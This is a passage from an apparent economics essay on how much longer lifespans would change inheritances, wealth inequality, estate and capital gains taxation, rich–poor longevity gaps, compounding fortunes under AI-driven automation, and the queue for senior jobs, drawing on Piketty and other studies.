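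inheritance flow = (private wealth ÷ national income) × adult death rate × (average wealth of the dying ÷ average wealth of living adults).

The formula is an accounting identity, so it holds however people behave. Suppose private wealth is six times national income, and people who die are 1.3 times as rich as the average adult (close to the French figure before adding gifts). If adulthood begins at 20, everyone dies at 82 and the population is steady, one adult in 62 dies each year. Annual inheritances are then 6 × 1/62 × 1.3, or 12.6 per cent of national income.

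The table's rows differ only in the death rate, except for the last row. In that row, people die at random ages, so those who die are on average no richer than anyone else.

| | Adults who die each year | Inheritance flow |
|---|---|---|
| Today's lifespans | 1 in 62 | 12.6% |
| Slow case, during the transition | 20% fewer deaths than today | 10%, falling to 9% |
| Slow case, afterwards | 1 in 72 | 10.8% |
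| Fast case, during the transition | 75% fewer deaths than today | 3%, falling to 2% |
| Fast case, afterwards | 1 in 92 | 8.5% |
| No-ageing case | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% |

The flow of inheritances keeps falling during each transition because the number of adults grows while deaths stay low. Over the forty years of the fast transition, heirs would receive a total of about one year's national income, instead of five years' worth.

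### Fewer deaths, larger estates

Piketty argues that longer lives need not shrink the inheritance flow in the long run, because people who die later may die richer. In his simplest model, all wealth is inherited. The model assumes that nobody saves from wages and that heirs save just enough of their returns for their fortunes to grow as fast as the economy.

People are thirty years younger than their parents, so they inherit thirty years before their own deaths. All the wealth therefore belongs to people in the last thirty years of life, who are aged 52 to 82 today and would be 82 to 112 in the fast case. Each year the oldest of these thirty cohorts dies and passes on a thirtieth of the total. With wealth at six times national income, annual inheritances equal 6/30, or 20 per cent, of national income at any life expectancy. Heirs in the fast case wait thirty years longer, but the average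 estate is worth 18 years of average income instead of 12.

If people also save from their wages, the result holds only when the economy grows slowly. In a fast-growing economy, young people earn far more than their parents did at the same age, so their savings soon exceed what the old have kept. The next table applies Piketty's formula for a country in which everyone saves the same share of income. It assumes that wealth stays at six times national income and that capital earns 30 per cent of that income.

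| Yearly economic growth | Flow if people die at 82 | Flow if people die at 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 20% | 20% |
| 1% | 18% | 16% |
| 2% | 16% | 14% |
| 5% | 13% | 10% |

These levels are mostly higher than 12.6 per cent because people in the model give nothing away before they die. At 2 per cent growth, thirty more years of life reduce the flow of inheritances by about a sixth. The flow would fall by a third if people who die were no richer relative to everyone else than before, so larger estates offset about half the effect of fewer deaths. A long AI boom would weaken this offset.

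Larger estates can't make up for the fall in deaths during a fast transition. To keep the inheritance flow at 12.6 per cent with 75 per cent fewer deaths, the people who die would have to be more than five times as rich as the average adult. Even in the model where all wealth is inherited, they are only about three times as rich.

### What if people spend it all?

There might also be nothing to inherit. In the simplest model of life-cycle saving, longer retirements make a country wealthier, but people still spend all their savings before they die.

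People can arrange this by buying an annuity, a contract that pays an income for life in return for a lump sum, but few do. Piketty estimates that annuities make up less than 5 per cent of French private wealth. Most retirees also spend their savings slowly, but today's retirees have state pensions and far fewer years to pay for than somebody who stops work at 65 and lives to 112. If the extra years are frail ones, the cost of care could use up the value of the house as well.

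State pensions greatly affect inheritances in one of Piketty's models, in which people retire at 60 and the economy grows by 2 per cent a year. If pensions replace 80 per cent of wages, people need few savings of their own and the inheritance flow is about 18 per cent of national income. Without state pensions, it is 12 per cent if people die at 70 and 7 per cent if they die at 80. Piketty regards these reductions as upper limits because the model assumes that every euro saved for retirement replaces one that would have gone to heirs. In another of his models, pensions barely affect the flow.

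Families with modest savings would probably leave less than they do now, because they would need the money for their own retirement. Rich families can't easily spend their fortunes even in 47 years of retirement, so a larger share of inherited wealth would come from them.

### The French record

France is the best place to check the theory, because its estate tax has covered almost everybody since 1791. Heirs have to file a return even for estates too small to tax, and they do so for about 65 per cent of adults who die. Piketty estimated the flow of inheritances from these returns and, separately, from national wealth, death rates and the wealth of each age group. The two series follow much the same path.

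| Period | French inheritance flow |
|---|---|
| 1820–1910 | 20–25% of national income |
| 1920s and 1930s | under 10% |
| 1950s | about 4% |
| 2008 | about 15% |

About half of the fall came from the collapse in private wealth, from more than six times national income in 1913 to little more than twice in 1949. Wartime destruction explains only a little over a tenth of this collapse, while inflation, rent controls and low share prices explain much more. Old people also had too little time to rebuild what they had lost, so for a while people who died had less wealth, on average, than those still alive.

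The flow then more than tripled, although people were living longer. Part of the increase came from the recovery of private wealth, so the share of wealth passed on each year is a better measure of the effect of longer lives. Between the nineteenth century and the 2000s, the adult death rate fell by about half, from over 2.2 per cent to under 1.2, but the share of wealth passed on fell only from about 3.4 to 2.6 per cent. Larger estates and gifts offset roughly half of the effect of the lower death rate, much as they do in the model at 2 per cent growth.

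Piketty projected an inheritance flow of about 16 per cent by 2040 if the economy grows by 1.7 per cent a year. It would reach 22 to 23 per cent after 2050 if growth slowed to 1 per cent and the after-tax return on wealth rose to 5 per cent. Part of the expected increase comes from the deaths of the baby boomers, who keep the French death rate unusually low while they are alive. A fast increase in lifespans would postpone most of it.

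Other countries show a similar pattern. Alvaredo, Garbinti and Piketty (2015) estimated that inherited wealth made up 70 to 80 per cent of private wealth in Europe until 1910, 30 to 40 per cent between 1950 and 1980, and 50 to 60 per cent around 2010. In Italy, inheritances and gifts have doubled as a share of national income since the mid-1990s, to about 15 per cent, according to the Stone Center (2025), a New York research centre that studies inequality.

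The Swiss research centre E4S found that bequests and gifts in Switzerland rose from 6.7 per cent of GDP in 2000 to 11.6 per cent in 2025. Growth in private wealth, from 2.9 to 4.2 times GDP, explains most of the increase. The share of wealth passed on each year also rose, from 2.3 to 2.8 per cent, although the Swiss already lived very long lives. Inheritances can evidently grow while life expectancy rises at its recent pace.

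### The American wealth transfer

Estimates of how much older Americans will pass on in the coming decades range from $36 trillion to $124 trillion, according to Lichtenberg. The highest, from the research firm Cerulli Associates, covers the years to 2048. The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and assume different growth in asset prices. The United States also has no good record of what people leave when they die. Sabelhaus (2024) explains in *Household Wealth Transfers in the United States* that the main survey of family finances collects data on inheritances and gifts during life, but researchers have to estimate bequests from the wealth of the living.

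Piketty's formula gives a rough check on the published estimates. American national income is about $25 trillion, so an inheritance flow of 12.6 per cent is a little over $3 trillion a year, or about $80 trillion over 25 years at today's incomes. That total would fall to about $60 trillion with the death rates of the slow case, and to less than $20 trillion with those of the fast case. Americans who plan around the published estimates are therefore assuming that death rates won't fall much.

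Children also have to wait for both parents to die, because married people usually leave most of their property to each other. Cerulli expects about $54 trillion of its total to go to surviving spouses first. Wives tend to be younger than their husbands and to live longer, so a child's age at inheritance usually depends on how long the mother lives. Thirty more years of good health would also give widows and widowers more time to remarry, and a younger second spouse could delay the children's inheritance further.

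### Does later inheritance widen inequality?

Most families would be waiting for a small sum. The median estate in Elinder and colleagues' Swedish data was worth about $14,000. Nearly a fifth of heirs received nothing, while the largest tenth of inheritances made up 56 per cent of the total.

Elinder and colleagues measured the effect on inequality by adding each inheritance to what the heir had owned the year before. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everybody owns the same amount, fell by 7 per cent, from 0.80 to 0.75. The richest tenth of heirs received about three times as much as heirs in the fourth tenth from the bottom, but this added only a twentieth to their wealth, while heirs in the fourth tenth more than doubled theirs. Swedish law also helps reduce inequality because heirs don't inherit debts. The gap in kronor between richer and poorer heirs still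 widened.

A Danish study, *The Role of Bequests in Shaping Wealth Inequality* (2016) by Simon Boserup, Wojciech Kopczuk and Claus Kreiner, followed people aged 45 to 50 and compared those who lost a parent with those who didn't. Inheritances again widened wealth gaps in kroner but narrowed them in relative terms. According to Elinder and colleagues, the equalising effect was larger in Denmark than in Sweden.

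The equalising effect doesn't last. Nekoei and Seim (2021), in *How Do Inheritances Shape Wealth Inequality?*, compared Swedes born in the same year who lost a parent at different ages. The average heir had used up the inheritance within ten years, while wealthy heirs still had theirs. Like other heirs, the wealthy spent more and worked less, but they earned high enough returns to pay for this without touching the original sum. So within a decade, inheritances had increased inequality. Elinder and colleagues still found an equalising effect after five years, which is consistent with a later reversal.

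The effect of inheritances on wealth inequality also depends on their size. *The influence of inheritances on wealth inequality in rich countries* (Morelli, Nolan and colleagues, 2025) used surveys from six countries and found that inequality generally falls when slightly more people inherit, but rises when the extra inheritances are among the largest 5 per cent. For the United States, a study cited by Van Langenhove (2026) calculated that spreading all inheritances and gifts evenly would cut the richest tenth's share of wealth by 16 percentage points, while other studies found that inheritances narrow inequality.

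Nobody has measured the effect of inheriting at 82, because most heirs in these studies are in their fifties and sixties. When Elinder and colleagues left out heirs aged 40 and under, the Gini coefficient fell by 6.3 per cent instead of 7. Younger heirs own less, so an inheritance changes their position more. A delay of thirty years would probably weaken the equalising effect further, and the money would certainly come too late to help heirs of modest estates pay off a mortgage or raise children.

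A delay need not make an heir poorer. If the parent leaves the money invested and spends none of it, the heir receives a larger sum later. But an heir who inherits at 82 can't use the money at 35, and banks rarely lend against a future inheritance because the parent could spend the money or change the will.

*Inheritances and inequality over the life cycle* (2021), by Pascale Bourquin, Robert Joyce and David Sturrock of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, projected that inheritances in Britain would add about 16 per cent to the lifetime incomes of people born in the 1980s, compared with 9 per cent for people born in the 1960s. For the 1980s cohort, the figure is about 29 per cent for those with parents in the richest fifth and 5 per cent for those with parents in the poorest fifth. People in the 1980s cohort will typically be around 64 when their last parent dies, about six years older than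 the 1960s cohort.

The fast case would hit the 1980s cohort especially hard. A parent born in 1954 would live until 2066, when a child born in 1984 would be 82. Most of that cohort would have only their earnings and any gifts from their parents throughout their working lives.

### Gifts, and bequests to grandchildren

Parents can shorten the wait by giving money to their children while still alive. In France, gifts equalled 20 to 30 per cent of the value of bequests in the 1950s and 1960s, and more than 80 per cent in the 2000s. Piketty thinks the most plausible reason is that wealthy parents realised how long they would live and wanted to help their children buy a flat or start a business sooner. Tax breaks may have added to the increase but did not start it.

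Gifts have made up for less of the delay than these figures suggest, because French parents typically make them only seven or eight years before they die. In Piketty's data, people received an inheritance or a gift at an average age of about 45. The growth in gifts stopped this age from rising for a while but did not lower it. If parents in the fast case gave away half their wealth eight years before death, their children would receive that half at 74.

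To keep the average age of receipt at 52, parents would have to hand over about 58 per cent of everything they pass on when the child is 30 and they are 60, with 52 years still to live. Few people could safely do that, because a 60-year-old doesn't know how long she will stay healthy or what care will cost, and she can't easily get the money back. Much of her wealth may also be in the house she lives in.

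Giving before death is more common in some countries than in others. Only 2 per cent of the Swedish heirs had received taxable gifts from the deceased in the ten years before the death, though families probably left some gifts unreported. Poorer Swedish parents gave smaller amounts than rich ones but a larger share of what they had, so counting gifts made inheritances look slightly more equalising. But if parents lived much longer, those with modest savings would need to keep more of them, and early gifts would come mainly from the rich.

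If every family left its property to grandchildren, people would inherit from their grandparents instead of their parents, at about the same age as now. The widow's grandson, for example, would be 54 when she dies at 112. But the generation in between would get nothing, and people like the widow's daughter, who would be 84 by then, may reasonably object.

Few people now leave their wealth to grandchildren instead of children. In France, children receive about 70 per cent of the value of estates and spouses about 10 per cent, and most of the rest goes to siblings, nephews and nieces. The law also often protects children's inheritances. In Sweden, for example, children can claim half of what they would have inherited without a will. The United States has a separate tax on large transfers that skip a generation, to stop rich families from avoiding a round of estate tax, but the exemption of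 $15 million per person means nearly all families can make such transfers without paying it.

### Taxes that wait for a death

A government that taxes estates would lose revenue as deaths became rarer. French taxes on inheritances and gifts take about 5 per cent of what people pass on. If people pass on the equivalent of 15 per cent of national income each year, these taxes raise roughly 0.7 per cent of national income. That revenue would fall to below 0.2 per cent during the fast transition if gifts fell along with bequests. The immediate loss would be manageable because the taxes raise so little. Italy collects less than 0.5 per cent of the value of bequests.

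Some governments hope to collect more from inheritance taxes. In *Inheritance Taxation in Ageing Europe*, a study for the European Commission, Barrios, Cruces and Grunberger (2026) expect inheritances in France, Germany, Italy and Spain to grow strongly over the coming decade. They calculate that reformed taxes could raise sizeable sums, though not enough to cover the cost of ageing populations. In the fast case, much of that revenue would arrive decades late, but pensions would still be due on schedule unless people worked longer.

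The delay happens only once in each family. In the long run, a child still inherits thirty years before their own death, so inheritance tax falls due every thirty years, as it does now. But whoever owns the property during the transition keeps it thirty years longer. A 40 per cent tax every thirty years costs a family about as much as a yearly tax of 1.7 per cent on its wealth. If sixty years pass between two deaths, the equivalent yearly rate is half that.

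American capital gains tax gives owners a stronger reason to keep assets until they die. An owner who sells an asset pays tax on the increase in its value since she bought it. If she keeps it until she dies, her heirs can sell it at once and pay no tax on that increase, because the law treats them as having bought it at its value on the day she died. If she gives it to them while she is alive, their gain is measured from the price she paid, and they owe the tax when they sell.

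If the widow's $200,000 house keeps rising in price by 5 per cent a year, selling it would cost her about $190,000 in tax at 82 and $1.1 million at 112, assuming a 20 per cent rate and the $250,000 exemption for a main home. If she still owned it when she died, neither bill would be due. The longer she lives, the more tax her family saves if she keeps the house until her death, and the more expensive it becomes to pass it on while her daughter is young enough to need it.

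The same rule applies to shares and businesses, whose owners can often borrow against them instead of selling. Someone who founds a company at 40 and keeps the shares can now expect to postpone tax on the gains for about 42 years. In the fast case, that would rise to 72 years, with the untaxed gains compounding throughout.

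## Would the rich live longest, and would their fortunes grow without limit?

Longer lives could favour the rich in two ways. The rich might buy treatments that other people can't afford, and they would have more years to reinvest what their wealth earns. Free treatment for everybody would make access equal but wouldn't stop fortunes from growing, because a billionaire who lives to 112 instead of 82 gets thirty more years of compound growth even if everyone else lives as long.

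### How much longer the rich already live

Chetty, Stepner and colleagues (2016), in *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States, 2001-2014*, matched American tax records with death records. At age 40, men in the richest 1 per cent could expect to live 14.6 years longer than men in the poorest 1 per cent. For women the gap was 10.1 years. Both gaps are larger than the ten years that everybody gains in the slow case. The gap also grew over the period, as life expectancy rose by 2.3 years for men in the richest 5 per cent and by 0.3 years for men in the poorest 5 per cent.

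In Spain, the gap in life expectancy between people with high and low incomes was more than eight years for men and five for women between 2012 and 2017, according to Ruvid's *La renta marca hasta ocho años de diferencia* (2026). *Association between wealth and mortality in the United States and Europe*, by Machado, Kyriopoulos and colleagues, looked at wealth instead of income among nearly 74,000 people aged 50 to 85. After allowing for smoking, education and existing illness, the richest quarter had a 40 per cent lower risk of death at any given time than the poorest quarter. By the rule that halving death rates adds eight years of life, this reduction would add about six. But the richest quarter of Americans survived only about as well as the poorest quarter of people in northern and western Europe, so survival also depends heavily on things that individual wealth doesn't buy.

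Access to doctors seems to explain less of the gap than one might expect. Chetty and colleagues found that poor Americans lived shorter lives in places where more people smoked, but found no significant link with access to medical care. Taxes pay for health care in Sweden, but the gap in life expectancy between men at the top and bottom of the income distribution grew from 3.5 years in the 1960s to 10.9 years in the 2010s (Hagen, Laun and colleagues, 2025, *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades*). Incomes became more equal during the first half of that period. The rich gained much more than the poor from the decline of preventable diseases, probably because they changed their habits sooner. The richest and poorest quarters gained almost equally from better treatment.

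A cheap drug might not narrow the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor, even if everybody took it. A gap of 14.6 years between the richest and poorest men means that the poorest die at about 3.5 times the rate of the richest at the same age. If the drug slowed ageing so that everyone's risk of death doubled every fourteen years instead of every eight, and that ratio stayed the same, both groups would live much longer but the gap would widen to about 25 years. It would narrow only if the drug also repaired some of the damage that makes poor people die younger.

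### How quickly do treatments become cheap?

In 2000, a year's supply of combination drugs for HIV cost about $10,000 per patient. The Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a copy for $350 in 2001, and programmes in poor countries now pay less than $50. Competition between manufacturers caused most of the fall in price, with some help from governments. Brazil, for example, overrode the patent on one AIDS drug in 2007.

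A pill against ageing could become cheap in the same way, because most of the cost of a new pill is research. Gene therapies are harder to make. Luxturna, which treats a rare inherited form of blindness, went on sale in the United States in 2018 at $850,000 for both eyes. Like ER-100, the reprogramming therapy for glaucoma, it uses a virus to carry genes into the eye. Luxturna's price is high partly because it has so few patients, and a treatment for ageing would have billions of potential customers. But treating the whole body would take far more virus than treating an eye.

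A temporary delay would still matter in a fast transition. In the fast case, average age at death rises by 7.5 years per decade, so if poorer people got every advance ten years after the rich, the gap between them would widen by 7.5 years. The extra gap would close only ten years after the last advance. In the slow case, the same delay would add two years to the gap.

Poor people who die before a treatment reaches them never benefit from it. The ethicist Chris Wareham makes this objection in Utrecht University's *Will billionaires be immortal?*, and he also doubts that treatments always reach the poor eventually. HIV drugs support his first point. They were effective from 1996, but most African patients had to wait until the mid-2000s or later, and millions died in the meantime.

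### Why richer societies might spend more on living longer

Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, explain why demand for such treatments could be enormous. People can use their income to live better or to live longer. A third car adds much less to a person's life than the first, but an extra year is worth at least as much to a rich person as to a poor one.

In the simplest version of their model, lifetime wellbeing is life expectancy multiplied by the wellbeing from one year's consumption. People do best when

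health spending ÷ other spending = *e*<sub>life</sub> ÷ *e*<sub>consumption</sub>.

Here *e*<sub>life</sub> is the percentage by which life lengthens when health spending rises by 1 per cent, and *e*<sub>consumption</sub> is the percentage by which a year's wellbeing rises when consumption rises by 1 per cent.

Suppose a year's wellbeing is 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is barely worth living. Suppose also that 1 per cent more health spending always lengthens life by 0.05 per cent.

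| Consumption (*c*) | Wellbeing per year | *e*<sub>consumption</sub> | Best share of spending on health | What an extra year of life is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 17% | 4 years' consumption |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 31% | 9 years' consumption |

The share of American spending that goes to health rose from 5.2 per cent in 1950 to 15.4 per cent in 2000. In most of Hall and Jones's simulations, the best share for 2050 is above 30 per cent, and the results range from 23 to 45 per cent. The actual share has grown much more slowly since 2000. Coey (2026) puts it at about 18 per cent of GDP now, up from about 16 per cent in 2007.

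The model gives high shares only if spending keeps adding years of life, and it adds few at older ages. Hall and Jones estimated that saving one year of life in 2000 cost about $39,000 for people in their early fifties and $379,000 for people in their early nineties. If nobody could live past 100 at any price, the share would stop rising.

Coey argues that AI could change this by moving life extension from "too hard" to "achievable at considerable expense". At that stage, people would have good reason to spend a great deal on it. If it became cheap, they could live longer without spending much more. A 70-year-old American can expect to live about 15 more years, but could expect about 50 if the risk of dying did not rise after 70.

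Hall and Jones asked what a whole society should spend and did not study rich and poor people separately, but their formula suggests that the rich would easily outbid everybody else. With the wellbeing function above, somebody who consumes ten times as much as a person at *c* = 5 would give up about 120 times as much for an extra year of life. If Coey is right about how expensive the treatment would be, poorer people would therefore depend on insurance or taxes to pay for it.

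### When people must buy life again and again

Paying once for a longer life is easier to manage than paying again every few decades. *Consequences of increased longevity on wealth, fertility, and population growth* (Bogojević, Balaž and Karapandža, 2008) models a treatment that gives a person one more adult lifetime of about thirty years and must be bought again when it runs out. In the model, anyone who can afford the treatment buys it, however little money they have left afterwards.

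In one of their examples, wealth grows by half in each adult lifetime and the treatment costs 3. The table follows three people without children.

| Wealth at the start | After one treatment | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | cannot afford it |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 9 | 10.5 | 12.75 |

Bogojević and colleagues call people who start with at least 6 "immortal", because each treatment leaves them no poorer than before. They call the rest "mortal". Some of these buy one or two extra lifetimes, but paying for treatment uses up their wealth faster than they can rebuild it. The dividing line is *E*/(*γ* − 1), where *E* is the price of a treatment and *γ* is the factor by which wealth grows in a lifetime.

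The descendants of mortals can sometimes become immortal, which Bogojević and colleagues call tunnelling. A couple who narrowly fail to afford the treatment spend nothing on it, so they can leave their combined wealth to an only child, who may start out rich enough to be immortal. In the simplest version of the model, with no pensions to pay for, tunnelling is impossible and the two groups never mix if wealth grows by less than a factor of about 1.62 per generation, or 1.6 per cent a year.

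The model's weakest assumption is that the price never changes. Each round lasts about thirty years, and patents usually last twenty, so the patent would usually expire before the second round. If the price halved to 1.5, the dividing line would fall from 6 to 3, and the person who started with 4 would be immortal. The model also leaves out health insurance and differences in pay. It is most useful as a warning about treatments that stay expensive and wear off, since a family could afford the first round and lose everything by the third.

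### What unequal lifespans could do to politics

Wareham expects the advantages of the rich to reinforce one another. Wealthy people get the best treatments, live longer, grow richer as their investments compound, and use the money to promote their political interests.

In *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, Blake (2025) writes that people in a democracy sometimes have to accept less than they could get because they take the interests of others seriously. He thinks this is easier when their lives follow a similar course. Rich and poor people both turn 30 and 50, and feel similarly about it. If the rich lived to 160 and the poor to 80, a fiftieth birthday would mean different things to them. Blake cites evidence that wealthy people already tend to blame poverty on the poor, and he fears that very different lifespans would make the poor look like another kind of creature. He doesn't regard this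 as a decisive argument against life extension.

Blake's worry is strongest if the treatment stays out of reach for a lifetime. In the fast case, a ten-year delay would temporarily widen the lifespan gap between rich and poor by about half the existing gap between the richest and poorest American men. Governments that pay for old people's care would also have a financial reason to supply a drug that keeps them healthy and working. The danger seems greater between countries, because a poor country may be unable to pay for an expensive treatment even if its voters want everyone to have it.

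### Thirty more years of compound growth

Suppose a fortune grows by 4 per cent a year, after tax and the owner's spending, in an economy that grows by 2 per cent. After thirty years, the fortune is (1.04/1.02)³⁰ = 1.79 times as large relative to the economy as at the start.

| How long the owner keeps the fortune | Size relative to the economy |
|---|---|
| 42 years (from age 40 to 82) | 2.3 times the starting size |
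| 72 years (from age 40 to 112) | 4.0 times |
| 300 years (possible in the no-ageing case) | 339 times |

Longer life also postpones the division of a fortune among heirs. If an owner dies at 82 with a fortune of 1,000 times the average income and leaves it to two children, each child has 895 times the average income thirty years later. If she lives to 112 instead, she has 1,790 times the average. Leaving aside estate tax, the family's total is the same in both cases, but in the second case one person controls all of it.

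When a fortune is split between two heirs every thirty years, each share keeps up with the economy only if the fortune grows about 2.3 percentage points a year faster than the economy does. If it grows only two points faster, each heir is slightly poorer, relative to everyone else, than the parent was. Once the fast transition is over, inherited fortunes again divide every thirty years. Only the fortunes that people build themselves gain permanently from longer lives, because each founder keeps one for longer.

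Large fortunes can't all grow at this rate indefinitely. If their owners hold 20 per cent of a country's wealth today, and total wealth grows only as fast as the economy, they would own 36 per cent after 30 years and all of it after 83 years. Well before that, the return on wealth would probably fall, because the country would have more machines than its workers could use.

### What if machines no longer needed workers?

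Trammell and Patel think AI could remove this limit. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument, in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), that wealth becomes concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. As the rich bought more equipment, the return on it fell and wages rose.

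Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Suppose capital earns 30 per cent of national income and the amount of capital per worker doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, the return falls so far that capital's share drops to about 18 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, the share rises to about 38 per cent. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital has been hard to substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

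If robots could do every job, a shortage of workers would no longer hold down the return on capital, and capital's share of income would approach 100 per cent, as in Restrepo's model. Income would then be at least as unequal as wealth. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and Trammell and Patel estimate that it is above 0.9 for listed shares. The highest national Gini coefficient on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

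They expect the gap to keep widening after that. Some of the fastest-growing companies are private, so only founders, employees and large investors can own them. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. Longer lives would add a gap between generations. Without wages to save, young people would depend on what their parents gave them, and might be poor for most of their lives and then extremely rich for the last two or three decades.

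Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share could rise a long way without approaching 100 per cent, and might settle at 60 or 70 per cent. For it to reach 100 per cent while human work is still worth something, buying another machine would have to remain worthwhile for investors however many already existed. AI hardware can lose about 30 per cent of its value in a year, mostly because better hardware comes out. If savers also want a return of 3 per cent, each new machine has to earn 33 per cent of its price every year. A shortage of land or energy could easily prevent that.

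Rapid obsolescence also leaves owners with much less than capital's share of output. Suppose capital receives 70 per cent of output in the situation Albrecht describes. If all of it lost value at 30 per cent a year, owners would need about 64 of the 70 points to replace the losses. They would have 6 points left to spend, while workers would have 30. This example is extreme because buildings last for decades, but it shows that capital can receive most of a country's output without its owners becoming correspondingly rich.

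Albrecht's argument about the endpoint is stronger than Trammell and Patel's, which requires a return that stays high forever. They disagree less about the forty years of the fast transition. Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share will rise as machines become better at replacing workers, and a rise to 60 per cent would be enough to make it much harder to catch up with the rich by working.

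They also disagree about the remedy. Trammell and Patel want a global tax on capital, with rates that rise with wealth. Albrecht objects that people would respond by saving less, so there would be fewer machines and wages would fall. His objection applies while production still needs workers, but not if wages have almost disappeared.

### How fortunes shrink

Most heirs spend their inheritance within a decade, as Nekoei and Seim found in Sweden, but the largest fortunes are hard to spend. Someone with $10 billion that earns 5 per cent a year would have to spend or give away $300 million a year to stop the fortune from outgrowing an economy that grows by 2 per cent. A yearly tax of 3 per cent on the fortune would have the same effect.

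Bad investments are a greater danger, especially for founders who keep most of their money in one company. When returns vary a lot from year to year, the typical fortune grows more slowly than the average one, by roughly half the variance of the returns. A single company's shares typically have a standard deviation of 30 per cent, which makes the difference 4.5 points. With average growth of 4 per cent, more than half of such fortunes would therefore shrink. Hendrik Bessembinder found in *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018) that most American shares since 1926 had earned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt. A longer life gives a founder more time to lose her fortune as well as to increase it, though she can avoid much of the risk by spreading her money across many companies.

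New firms also push old fortunes down the rankings. Only 34 of the 400 people on *Forbes* magazine's first list of the richest Americans, in 1982, were still listed in 2014, according to *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (2015) by Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu. Many of the others had died, so longer lives would have kept more of them on the list. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to end if AI systems start the new companies, because the profits would go to whoever already owned the AI.

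Divorce, like death, can split a fortune. When Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, divorced in 2019, MacKenzie Scott received a quarter of the couple's shares in the company, worth about $36 billion, and she has since given away more than $20 billion. If a marriage has a 1 per cent chance of ending in divorce each year, the chance is about a third over 42 years and about half over 72 years. But many rich couples sign agreements that limit the division.

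Wars and governments have destroyed fortunes that had survived everything else. Medieval English monasteries were owners that never died, married or divided their land among heirs. Kings and lords collected payments when an ordinary landholder died, so they lost income whenever land passed to the Church. Edward I restricted such transfers in 1279, but the monasteries still held perhaps a quarter of the country's farmland in the 1530s. Henry VIII then closed them and took their land within about five years.

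## Would older workers hold back younger ones?

A hospital department has only one head, so if the widow runs hers until she is 80 instead of 67, the younger doctor who hopes to succeed her has to wait thirteen years longer. The delay does not put the younger doctor out of work, because the number of jobs in a country can grow with the number of people who want one.

A 70-year-old who stays at work doesn't necessarily keep a younger person out, because the number of jobs in a country isn't fixed. Economists call the belief that it is fixed the lump-of-labour fallacy. Older people who work earn and spend, which creates work for others. They also don't need a pension yet, so employers and younger workers pay lower contributions, and hiring becomes cheaper. About 60 million Americans had a job in 1950 and more than 160 million have one now, as the baby boomers, millions of immigrants and women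 who had previously stayed at home found work.

### Do more older workers mean fewer young ones?

From the 1970s, many European governments paid older people to retire early, often in the hope of freeing jobs for the young. Gruber, Milligan and Wise (2010) reviewed studies of twelve rich countries in *Introduction and Summary*, the opening chapter of a book on pensions and youth employment, and found no sign that the number of jobs was fixed. Where more older people worked, more young people usually did too. Paying older people to leave lowered employment among young and mid-career people, according to NBER's *Social Security, Retirement, and Youth Employment* (2009). France, for example, lowered its normal pension age from 65 to 60 in 1983, and youth unemployment was higher in the following years.

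Some of this pattern would appear even if older workers did take jobs from the young, because employment tends to rise at every age in a boom and fall in a recession. Governments are also more likely to offer early retirement when young people are already losing their jobs, which makes the policy look worse than it is. Gruber and colleagues reduced the distortion from booms and recessions by looking at changes in pension rules as well as employment.

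American evidence is similar. Pew Charitable Trusts' *When Baby Boomers Delay Retirement, Do Younger Workers Suffer?* compared states and found that employment among older and younger workers rose and fell together, even after allowing for differences in the states' industries and populations. During the recession, each extra percentage point of employment among baby boomers was associated with 0.28 per cent higher hourly wages for the young, though the statistical evidence for this link was weak.

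Longer careers would therefore probably not cause mass youth unemployment. But these studies measure employment, not seniority, so a 35-year-old counts the same whether they are still a junior doctor or run a department.

### The arithmetic of a queue

In an organisation of constant size,

openings per year = number of posts ÷ average number of years that people hold them.

If people stay in a post twice as long, half as many openings arise each year. Suppose a hospital has 20 department heads, who each serve for 17 years, from age 50 to 67. About 1.2 posts (20/17) then become free each year. The table shows what happens if the leaving age rises to 80 over the forty years of the fast case.

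| | Heads start at | Heads leave at | Openings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 | 67 | 1.2 |
| During the transition | rising from 50 to 63 | rising from 67 to 80 | 0.8 |
| Afterwards, if heads start at 50 | 50 | 80 | 0.7 |
| Afterwards, if heads start later | 63 | 80 | 1.2 |

The second row uses the same formula as the one for deaths. The leaving age rises by thirteen years over forty years, or about a third of a year per calendar year, so about a third fewer heads leave each year.

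If births are constant, the people born in any one year will, in the long run, get as many years in top posts between them as before, however long they live. Twenty posts provide twenty years in post every calendar year, which is twenty years for each birth cohort. But people get those years later in life, or fewer people share them. Those in post when the transition to longer lives begins gain extra years, and everybody behind them waits longer.

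Growth can shorten the wait for promotion. If the average head stays for 30 years instead of 17, the hospital would have to increase its posts by about 2.5 per cent a year to keep producing 1.2 openings annually. After 40 years it would have about 55 departments instead of 20. In the fast case the population grows by 37 per cent, so the country might need 27 department heads for every 20 it needs now. Those 27 posts would produce about 0.9 openings a year, still more than a fifth fewer than the 20 produce today. Courts and legislatures usually keep the same number of seats as the population grows, so growth would seldom add openings there.

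One retirement can lead to several promotions. When a hospital's head doctor retires, a deputy takes over, a senior doctor becomes deputy, a junior doctor becomes senior, and the hospital hires a new junior. The sociologist Harrison White described such sequences in *Chains of Opportunity* (1970). A head who stays delays three promotions and a hire, and most of the people affected have never competed for her job.

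The arithmetic applies best to posts that people keep until they retire, such as those of senior doctors, tenured professors and partners in law firms. Chief executives of large American companies typically last less than ten years, so staying healthy to 90 would have little effect on how often their jobs open up. In the no-ageing case, a hospital whose 20 department heads never resigned would have one opening about every fifty years. Openings would be more frequent in practice, because some heads would surely get bored and leave or lose the job for doing it badly.

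### Italy's sudden pension reform

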